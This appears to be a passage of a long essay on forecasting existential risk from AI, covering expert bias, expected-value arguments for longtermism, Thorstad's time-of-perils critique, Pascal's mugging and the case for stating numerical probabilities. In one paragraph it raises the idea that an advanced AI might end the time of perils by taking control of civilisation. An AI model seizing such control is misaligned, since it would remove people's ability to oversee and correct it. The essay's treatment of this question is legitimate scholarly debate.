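Self-selection could explain why estimates match priorities, since people who already think the risk is high may choose to work on it, but this is hard to confirm. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher probabilities. This could mean that the arguments persuade those who study them, or that people who are already alarmed spend more time thinking about the subject.

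Self-selection can also make estimates too low. Someone who thinks AI has a 25% chance of destroying humanity may decide not to build it, which leaves the profession to people who are less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest this as one reason surveys of AI researchers might understate the danger. They add that researchers' intuitions about how easily they can solve the safety problem might have the same effect.

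Companies that develop AI have an interest in low estimates if high ones lead to regulation. They may also gain from high ones, which make their products sound powerful. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is hard to tell from their financial interests alone whether they should have signed it. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, and a writer known for calling the danger exaggerated would lose standing by changing sides.

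In the XPT, the superforecasters gave lower estimates of the risk than the experts did, and early results show that they underestimated AI progress by more. These results also fit badly with the idea that worried people exaggerate everything about AI, though the experts could still be biased about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute later studied 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists recommended the 11 experts in the worried group. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. This makes it hard to tell whether any differences between the groups came from their arguments, their professions or their social circles.

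Proof that a person is biased would not show that their estimate is wrong. If the estimate comes from an argument, a critic can check the argument and ignore the person's motives. But some estimates of existential risk come from a person's overall judgement rather than a calculation. Bias matters a great deal for these estimates, because the person's reliability is most of the evidence for them.

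### How to separate the explanations

The most useful study would follow people from before they enter the field. Researchers could ask students for their estimates when they first join a course or reading group, then ask them again every year, even if they leave. Self-selection would mean that the students who stay were already more worried at the start than those who leave, while motivated reasoning or deference would make their estimates rise afterwards.

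A training programme with more good applicants than places offers a better comparison. Applicants who just missed a place wanted to join as much as those who just got one, so the two groups should begin with similar estimates. Suppose both groups start at 20%, and five years later the accepted applicants estimate 30% and the rejected ones 22%. Taking part would then account for about eight points of the accepted applicants' ten-point increase.

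Those eight points could still reflect either learning or bias. To tell them apart, researchers could give people arguments of equal quality for high and low risk and ask them to find the flaws. Psychologists have done something similar with capital punishment, and found that people judged arguments stronger when they already agreed with the conclusion. If worried people and sceptics were equally lenient towards their own side, their bias would not favour high estimates in particular.

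To test whether funders influence estimates, a survey could randomly assign grant recipients to answer anonymously or under their own names. A large gap between the two sets of answers would suggest that people adjust what they say in public. The survey would not detect how grants have already shaped who works in the field.

We can also check for bias without knowing the true risk, by looking at whether people revise their estimates up or down. Someone who estimates the risk at 15% but expects careful criticism to lower that number should lower it now. Unbiased estimates should therefore rise about as much as they fall across many reviews. Two of the best-known revisions went in opposite directions. Carlsmith raised his estimate, while the median among AI experts in the XPT fell. A few dozen more revisions, made after reviews by critics the estimators had not chosen, would be far more informative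 than another poll of people who already work on the problem.

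## Multiplying uncertain probabilities by enormous stakes

Some philosophers think the case for preventing extinction would hold despite almost any error in the estimates. They argue that the future could contain so many people that even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than anything else we could do with the money. Their argument does tolerate large errors in the probability of a catastrophe this century, but it is much more sensitive to the assumption that humanity, if it survives the century, will last for a very long time.

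### Where the inputs come from

The best-known calculation is in a 2013 paper by Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes and criticises. Bostrom supposed that Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and called this conservative. It comes to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected

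$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8} = 100 \text{ million lives.}$$

Bostrom estimated that a future in which minds run on computers could contain 10⁵² lives. He gave that figure a 1% chance of being right, assumed a reduction in risk of only 10⁻²⁰, and reported a gain worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. The product is 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he reported. The error made no difference to his conclusion, which shows how completely the population figure dominates the calculation. Bostrom calculated his populations from how many people the available resources could support, and for how long, so they are estimates of capacity rather than forecasts.

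In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use smaller populations and compare the results with spending the money on malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most, or nearly so, in deciding what to do now. Their main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10²⁴, and they also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. For the lowest figure, they assume ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years and give no weight to digital minds or settling space.

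Their figure for AI has two parts. Surveys such as the 2008 Oxford questionnaire and the 2016 poll of AI researchers tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, so Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% as a cautious floor. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully aimed spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen:

$$0.1\% \times 1\% = 0.001\% = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

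The 1% is their own judgement. They say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. An earlier draft, quoted in *against longtermism*, just asked readers to suppose that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001%. The two factors in the 2021 paper multiply to exactly 0.001%, so the writers may have chosen that figure before they had reasons for it.

Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for other dangers. These are the expected lives saved per $100:

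| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health care against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, only AI safety beats bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. It also has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid estimate starts from an estimated collision rate, and the pandemic estimate starts from two ranges calculated by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. The AI estimate starts from opinion surveys and a guess about what spending can achieve.

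Greaves and MacAskill partly sympathize with the complaint that such inputs are arbitrary, but think only unreasonable inputs would reverse the result. If there were 10¹⁴ future people and a 0.001% risk from AI, and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that risk, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than it would if spent on bed nets. They consider this combination of inputs unreasonable, but admit that the point is contentious. However, even 10¹⁴ people is a generous figure for anyone who thinks the world is very dangerous, because humanity would have to survive for a million years to reach it.

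### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what happens if later centuries are as dangerous as this one. He builds on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life that we survive is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

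At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later centuries alone. Our chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth this century plus everything after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The risk cancels out because a 1% cut removes more danger when *r* is high, but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects exactly balance. A 1% cut is worth 0.01*v* whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, and even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value. If the same risk applies to every century, Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 doesn't support the claim that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important, though people often quote it for that purpose.

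Thorstad tests several assumptions that might restore the enormous stakes, but none makes the value of reducing risk astronomical. At a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.5*v* if the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, and 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of *v* without such growth.

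They aren't trivial either. Take Greaves and MacAskill's ten billion lives per century and their 1 in 100,000 reduction for $1 billion, but assume a constant total risk of 20%. The expected gain is

$$10^{10} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{0.2} = 500{,}000 \text{ lives,}$$

or $2,000 per life. That is half the price of saving a life with bed nets. But the unsupported 1% could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two, so on these assumptions nobody could say with any confidence which was the better use of the money.

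### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to restore the enormous stakes is the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In the simplest version, the risk is *r* this century and *s* in every later one. Getting through this century is then worth *v*/*s*, and cutting its risk by a fraction *f* gains

$$fr \times \frac{v}{s} = \frac{frv}{s}.$$

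With *f* = 1%, *r* = 20% and *s* = 0.01%, the gain is 20*v*. If the risk stays at 20% for good, the gain is 0.01*v*, which is 2,000 times smaller. A person who is unsure which is true can weight the two results by their credence in the time of perils:

| Credence in the time of perils | Expected gain from a 1% cut |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20*v* |
| 10% | 2.0*v* |
| 1% | 0.21*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.030*v* |
| 0.01% | 0.012*v* |
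| 0% | 0.010*v* |

The two possibilities contribute equally to the value when the credence in the time of perils is about 1 in 2,000. The time of perils supplies nearly all the value if the credence is well above that, and hardly matters if it is well below. So the result depends on whether the right credence is nearer 1% or 0.01%, and nobody has a track record showing they can tell those apart for a claim about the next million years.

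The figure of 20*v* also depends on the perils lasting only one century. With the other inputs unchanged, Thorstad's formula gives 16*v* if they last for two centuries, 2.7*v* for ten, 0.3*v* for twenty and 0.01*v* for fifty. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, explains this decline with an example. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and a long life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but someone who faces those odds every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the time.

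A later risk of 0.01% per century is very low. It equals the strictest upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from the survival of our genus, and those bounds cover only natural hazards. For the total risk to be that low, weapons, accidents and every future technology would have to add almost nothing.

It is unclear why the risk would fall that far. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk enough. A world government would care about everyone's survival, not just that of one country's citizens. But the largest countries already contain at least a twentieth of humanity, so uniting them would make safety at most 20 times more important to the people in charge, while the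 risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000.

Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some assumptions, existential risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. But in this model the risk comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction mainly blame new technology. The result also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but the same people say societies spend far too little.

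These replies are fair, but they leave out the argument that matters most to many people who fear AI. An advanced AI system might end the time of perils by taking control of civilisation and managing its other risks. *High risk, low reward* mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. People who find it plausible that such a system will exist soon can explain how risk might drop suddenly and stay low, but they also have reason to worry about what else the system would do.

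The risk could also decline gradually. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more realistic paths of risk. Suppose, for example, that the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on. This requires no dramatic change, because each century humanity survives is some evidence that such centuries are survivable. Over a billion years the future is worth about 58*v*, and a 1% cut in this century's risk is worth about 0.15*v*. That is 15 times the gain under constant risk, but less than a hundredth of the 20*v* from a sudden drop.

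### Three alleged mistakes

In the 2023 paper, Thorstad applies this kind of reasoning to published calculations. He accuses Bostrom of confusing the risk in one century with the total risk over all of them. Bostrom's 100 million lives require an extra 10⁻⁸ chance that humanity lasts for the full billion years, which is 10 million centuries. For even that small a chance of surviving so long at a constant risk, we need

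$$(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-8}, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.0000018.$$

The risk per century would have to be about 2 in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. A change of a millionth of a percentage point sounds tiny but would take an immense and permanent improvement in safety.

The next alleged mistake is to ignore background risk. Preventing an engineered pandemic gains little if a nuclear war or a hostile AI ends humanity soon afterwards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a humanity spared from biological catastrophe would continue at ten billion people for a million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost of each year of life saved by their $250 billion programme, first with a total risk of 20% per century, and then also assuming that the programme lowers biological risk only in this century. These are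 the results for the two methods that didn't use the Oxford survey:

| Basis of the risk estimate | Original cost | With 20% total risk | Benefit in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power laws | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the programme, which had looked competitive, is now far too expensive. But when Thorstad sets the total risk at 1% per century instead of 20%, adding background risk barely changes the original costs, so the correction is only as reliable as the estimate of total risk it uses.

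Neither of these is a mistake if the time of perils hypothesis is true. If later risk is close enough to zero, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ adds about 10⁻⁸ to the chance of a billion-year future, and Bostrom's calculation works. Thorstad mostly leaves the hypothesis out of this paper, so the corrections show how much the published figures depend on it, but not that it is false.

Thorstad's objection about population is more independent. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people a region could support, while demographers estimate how many are likely to live there. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which that average settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. MacAskill had imagined 5 × 10¹⁶, more than a million times as many. With 30 billion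 future people, Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 reduction in extinction risk would save an expected 300,000 of them for $1 billion. That is about $3,300 per life, again close to the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

Thorstad also considers a much more optimistic future, using a model by Christian Tarsney in which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, preventing extinction beats global health spending if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. But settlers might stay on each planet until it gets crowded. If they stay a thousand years and the next star is five light-years away, humanity spreads 20 times more slowly, and preventing extinction wins only if the later risk is below about 0.15% per century.

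Assuming that the birth rate never recovers is also a bold extrapolation. Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups or new technology will reverse the decline, and may be right, but even a small chance of a reversal can account for most of the expected number of future people. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, the best guess is ten billion people per century for a million years, but a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years makes the expected number of future people 100 times larger.

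### Is a 1% credence enough?

In a 2025 blog post about *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Thorstad co-edited, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell turned that point into a general rule. Chappell argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if they are low according to a model that deserves 99% credence. Thorstad had written in his papers that the time of perils hypothesis was "probably false" and the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell wrote that to show the expected stakes are low, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely. Chappell allowed an exception for cases where an equally extreme and equally credible opposite scenario cancels the first one out.

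Chappell is right about the arithmetic. A hypothesis with a 40% chance of being true is probably false, yet the expected gain from a 1% cut would still be 8*v*. Thorstad needs a credence well below 1 in 2,000 to keep the gain near 0.01*v*, and "probably false" doesn't imply a credence that low.

Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* in December 2025, calling Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit". In this gambit, someone makes a strong claim about the far future, gives little evidence for it, and then says it surely deserves a probability of at least 1%, which is enough to make the argument work.

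Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. Pascal's wager says that a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and the usual reply is that some other god might punish believers. Thorstad makes a similar point with the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He says that naming such scenarios settles nothing, because someone can always name another, so people have to argue about which are plausible.

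Thorstad also thinks that very low probabilities are normal for strong claims about the far future. There are countless such claims, most of them are incompatible with each other, and the probabilities of incompatible claims can't add up to more than 100%. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce enormous values require risk to be 10% to 20% this century, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

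Finally, the discounts multiply. A longtermist who assigns a 1% probability to the time of perils, 1% to a huge population and 1% to the relevant moral theory has divided the stakes by a million. Twelve such discounts divide them by 10²⁴, which would cancel Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. This assumes that each 1% is conditional on the earlier claims being true. The later discounts should be smaller if the claims support each other. They may do so, since a civilisation that has been safe for a million years is more likely to have grown large.

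In a comment under the post, Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% only illustrated how expected value works and was not meant to persuade someone who thinks the right number is negligible. He also said the carols scenario didn't undermine his argument, because his exception already covered scenarios that cancel out, and he found it far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter gave a good reason for this difference in credibility, which is that people want to survive and will work towards a safer world, while hardly anyone will work towards compulsory carols.

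The disagreement over how likely the time of perils is therefore remains largely unresolved. Thorstad has given reasons for a low probability but hasn't shown that it must be below 1 in 2,000. Chappell has shown what follows if the probability is 1%, without arguing for that figure. People can also choose a number like 1% because they want to sound modest, as titotal's friend Ed did with the supervolcano. Thorstad quotes a blogger who took the gambit to its limit, arguing that any chance above zero of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. Evidence could overturn a calculation like that only by reducing the chance to exactly zero.

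### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. You think the story is almost certainly false. But the stranger can make the number astronomically larger by adding a few symbols, which hardly makes the story less believable. If the number is large enough, the expected loss from refusing exceeds five dollars, and someone who maximises expected value has to pay.

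Bostrom retold it in 2009 as a conversation between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward of 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life. Pascal gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so its expected value is

$$10^{18} \times 10^{-16} = 100 \text{ happy days,}$$

and the wallet is worth only about one. Pascal hands it over. Choosing a lower probability wouldn't have helped, because the mugger asks for the probability before naming the reward.

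One solution is to lower the probability at least as fast as the promised reward rises. The economist Robin Hanson justified this by arguing that if a vast number of people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so you should be extremely surprised to find that you are one of them. Chappell treats muggers roughly this way and finds existential risk far more credible. But the same reasoning counts against the claim that people alive today can decide whether 10²⁴ others will ever live.

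Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists proposals by Condorcet (about 10⁻⁵), Borel (10⁻⁶) and the philosopher Bradley Monton (5 × 10⁻¹⁶). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider "fanaticism", or chasing tiny chances of enormous rewards, one of the most pressing objections to their view. They answer that their probabilities may not be small enough for the objection to apply. Driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in 1 million risk of death, a tenth of their 1 in 100,000, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt.

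That is a good answer for a government with a billion dollars to spend. A donor who gives $100 buys a 1 in 1 trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is above Monton's threshold but far below the other two. Thorstad adds that the 1 in 100,000 covers only the chance that the spending works. Multiplying it by the chances that the time of perils is real and that several other doubtful assumptions hold could bring the total below even Monton's threshold.

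Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing to chase small chances has strange results too. Suppose you would always accept a 0.1% smaller chance of success in return for a prize ten times as large. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 23,000 of them, your chance of winning anything is 1 in 10 billion. To avoid this, you have to refuse a trade that looks just as good as the ones before it. They also show that a cautious rule can make the best choice depend on what happened in remote parts of space and time that nobody can affect.

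### Correcting for noisy estimates

Pascal knows what the mugger is offering, but in practice someone has to estimate the value of a project, and the estimate can be wrong. A commenter on the forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* objected that longtermists have to estimate the expected value of a particular project, with the errors that involves, rather than just assume that some projects have an enormous expected value.

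Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had worked out what this implies in 2011. The prior here is how good projects usually are, and a noisy estimate should move us only a little way from it. If the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and spread *t*, and the estimate *x* has a normally distributed error with spread *e*, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{m/t^2 + x/e^2}{1/t^2 + 1/e^2}.$$

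Suppose typical projects have a mean value of 0 and a spread of 1. Someone proposes a project with an estimated value of 1,000 and an error of 1,000. The adjusted value is

$$\frac{0 + 1{,}000/1{,}000{,}000}{1 + 1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.001.$$

A project with an estimate of 2 and an error of 1 has an adjusted value of 1. That is 1,000 times the adjusted value of a project with an estimate and error of 1,000, even though its original estimate was 500 times smaller. When the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of 1 adjusts to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to 0.001. Past a certain point, then, a bigger claim should make us less interested. Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging, where the mugger makes an enormous claim and offers no evidence for it.

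The problem gets worse when people compare many projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten charities each save exactly 100 lives, and an evaluator's estimates are unbiased but typically off by 20. The highest estimate will average about 131, because it belongs to the charity the evaluator overestimated most. If the typical error is a factor of ten, as it easily could be for existential risk, the winner will typically look about 35 times better than it is.

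The optimizer's curse favours the options that people know least about, because estimates of their value have the largest errors. In Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, AI safety had the weakest evidence and the highest estimated value. The curse would produce this result, but so would AI safety really being the best option.

Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommend pulling every estimate towards a prior. But the prior is a judgement too, and Karnofsky's result depends mostly on his prior having a spread of 1. If projects vary more and the spread is 10, the estimate of 1,000 adjusts to about 0.1 instead of 0.001. With a spread of 100 it adjusts to about 10, and with a spread of 1,000 to 500.

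The shape of the prior matters as much. Under a bell curve with a spread of 1, a project worth 1,000 is practically impossible. Suppose instead that project values vary by multiples, with a median of 1 and a typical spread of a factor of ten, and that the estimate of 1,000 could easily be off by a factor of 1,000. The same formula, applied to the logarithms, then gives an adjusted median of about 2 and a mean of about 22, which is some 22,000 times the 0.001 from the bell curve.

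Researchers have measured the results of many ordinary charitable programmes, so they can check which prior fits them, but they have no such record for attempts to prevent extinction. A sceptic can put those attempts in the same class as other charitable projects, few of which do an extraordinary amount of good. A longtermist can reply that no other charitable project has tried to protect everyone who might live in the future, and that a prior based on malaria programmes rules out the possibility of extraordinary good before anyone looks at the evidence.

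## Whether decisions need a number

The sceptic and the longtermist disagree about the right prior, but both assume that decisions should start from probabilities. Other critics reject that assumption and would rather have no probability of extinction than an invented one. Defenders of the numbers reply that people who refuse to state a probability still have to act on some view of the risk, and that an unstated view is harder to correct.

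### What a bet can show

A classic argument for treating beliefs as probabilities, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, uses bets. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 10% for a catastrophe through loss of control of AI and 5% for a catastrophe from AI by any route. Different people gave these answers, but suppose that one person, Clara, believed both. She would think $10 a fair price to pay for a ticket worth $100 if loss of control causes a catastrophe. She would also think $5 a fair price at which to sell a ticket worth $100 if AI causes a catastrophe in any way. Leaving aside the problem of collecting the money, these are her results:

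| What happens | Ticket she bought | Ticket she sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through loss of control | +$90 | −$95 | −$5 |
| Catastrophe from AI by another route | −$10 | −$95 | −$105 |
| No catastrophe from AI | −$10 | +$5 | −$5 |

Clara's bets lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can have a Dutch book made against them. Two proofs from 1955 show that, with some restrictions on the bets, nobody can make a Dutch book against odds that obey the rules.

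So the argument supports coherence, which means a person's probabilities must fit together. Clara could become coherent by lowering her 10% to 4%, by raising her 5% to 12%, or by replacing both with one in a million. The theorem gives no reason to prefer any of these. A bookmaker couldn't guarantee a profit against either Soares's 77% or Thorstad's 0.00002%, provided each man assigns the remaining probability to the other outcomes.

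The argument also doesn't show that Clara needs a number, since she can refuse to bet. It assumes that she has a single price at which she would either buy or sell. If she would buy the $100 ticket only for less than $1 and sell it only for more than $20, no bookmaker could be sure of profiting from her on that ticket.

### The case for made-up numbers

In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a more practical defence of made-up probabilities. He describes a student who refused to estimate the chance that a computer would break down in the next month, because any figure would be made up. Alexander answers that even a made-up 5% conveys that computers seldom break. If the true figure is 20%, the guess is too low by a factor of four but still better than a random number between 0 and 100.

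Few critics want random numbers, of course. They want people to use ordinary judgement, which Alexander thinks is often worse than arithmetic on guesses. One of his examples is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is

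$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 7.8\%.$$

Most doctors say about 80%. A doctor who had forgotten the 1% and guessed 3% would get 20%, and one who guessed 10% would get 48%. Both answers are too high, but closer to the correct answer than 80%.

The guess does little harm here because the formula is right and the test's accuracy is known. In an estimate of extinction risk from AI, nearly every input is a guess, and the errors can be far larger than a factor of four or ten. Alexander himself warns that explicit calculation can lead people into Pascal's mugging, which common sense is good at avoiding. He recommends consulting both calculation and common sense.

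He returned to the subject in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), arguing that one-off events such as a Mars landing or the destruction of humanity by AI can have probabilities too. "Very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, but percentages can distinguish the two. He also denies that a probability has to convey how much its author knows, since anyone can ask what it is based on. A coin that you know is fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing which way.

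You might estimate a 50% chance of heads both for a coin you know is fair and for one whose bias you don't know. That estimate is enough for a single toss, but the amount of evidence behind it matters for what to do next. Ten heads in a row shouldn't change your estimate for the fair coin. If you began by thinking every degree of bias equally likely, the same ten heads should raise your estimate for the other coin from 50% to 92%. A government that knows how much evidence is behind its estimate can judge whether to pay for more research before acting. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on this point, and add that forecasts of extinction by AI lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely.

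### Numbers that other people can check

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that when a claim has a number, it is easier to compare and update it and to hold its author accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much.

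One of Hickman's examples shows the benefit in a way she may not have intended. An optimist puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The optimist gives such an attack a 1% chance. But then the chance of an attack followed by an existential catastrophe is already

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

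which is ten times the optimist's estimate of the whole risk. A bookmaker could make a Dutch book out of this. Hickman describes the change as a tenfold update, though it is a thousandfold one, and a real tenfold update would have been coherent. If the optimist had said only "extremely unlikely" and "still unlikely, but more worrying", nobody could have found the mistake.

Hickman also gives the real case of a Metaculus question, posted in December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that no invasion would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone can now look up who took the danger seriously and when.

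Nobody will be able to score extinction forecasts in this way, so forecasters have to be held accountable on questions that resolve sooner. Hickman suggests giving less weight to people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress. This is sensible for forecasts of AI progress, but in the XPT's early results, accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate significantly with estimates of the long-run risks. Her advice to policymakers is more useful. She thinks they should focus more on the events that would come before a catastrophe than on the spread of final estimates, and should ask forecasters in advance how each event would change their minds.

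### Comparing guesses with measurements

Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, accepts expected-value calculations when there are data to put into them. His *against longtermism* attacks an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which a donor called Shivani has $10,000 to give. Bed nets save a life for about $3,500, so her money would save about three lives. On the draft's assumptions, which include 10¹⁵ future people, it would save an expected 100,000 lives if spent on AI safety and 100 if spent on preventing a repressive world government.

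Masrani objects that the malaria figure comes from careful measurement and the other two from numbers "pulled out of thin air". Using the same arithmetic for all three hides this difference. Since no data constrain the invented inputs, an advocate can choose ones large enough to beat any charity. Masrani remarks that Shivani could have left her money where it was if the draft had assumed only ten trillion future people. That is true of the world-government calculation, whose result falls to one life, but the AI calculation would still give 1,000.

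In the discussion of *A case against strong longtermism*, the forum post that introduced his essay, Masrani proposes comparing subjective probabilities only with each other, and never with probabilities derived from data. One commenter replied that even the estimates for malaria nets include some subjective judgements. Masrani's rule also doesn't help a donor choose between nets and AI safety. If she funds only what researchers have measured, she is in effect treating the rest as worthless, which is also a guess. Karnofsky's method of pulling noisy estimates towards a prior addresses the same worry while still allowing the comparison.

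*Thoughts on a case against strong longtermism Masrani* makes a different complaint, that Masrani treats some of Greaves and MacAskill's tentative examples as if longtermism logically required them. A longtermist could reject the AI calculation and still think the far future matters most.

Masrani also objects on mathematical grounds that the expected size of the future is undefined. There are infinitely many possible futures, because somebody could shout "1" in one, "2" in another, and so on. Masrani compares them to infinitely many black and white balls, which can be arranged in a row so that half appear to be black, or two-thirds, or almost all. Masrani argues that without a natural order, the "probability" of black is meaningless.

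Max Daniel and Elliott Thornley, two of the commenters, answered that this argument would also rule out ordinary probabilities. Somebody could shout any of infinitely many numbers while a die is in the air, yet the chance of rolling a 1 is still one in six, because we group the possible futures by the face of the die. A longtermist can likewise group them by whether humanity survives the century.

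Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, replies with an invented gamble called the Pasadena game, whose expected value is the infinite series

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} + \dots$$

In this order the terms add up to about 0.69, but rearranging them can produce any total, so the game has no definite expected value. If you think there is any chance you will play it after ordering a pizza, the expected value of ordering the pizza is undefined too. Masrani concludes that probability is a tool, and that we don't have to give every belief a number. We give the die a one in six chance because doing so is useful. When we do use a number, we should be able to defend our assumptions with data or a physical theory.

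This is a reasonable view of probability, but holding it means giving up the claim that infinity was the problem. A longtermist can also set aside the Pasadena game and the shouting, as Masrani acknowledges. The remaining objection, that there are no data about the distant future, is a matter of degree. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, states it in a form that can be tested with a model: our effects on the far future may be so hard to predict that short-term effects mostly determine the expected value of what we do.

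### What a government has to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts in academic research, and think they may help companies and other private decision makers. They worry about governments using them, because governments can force people to comply. In their view, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would burden some people much more than others, and those people are entitled to an explanation.

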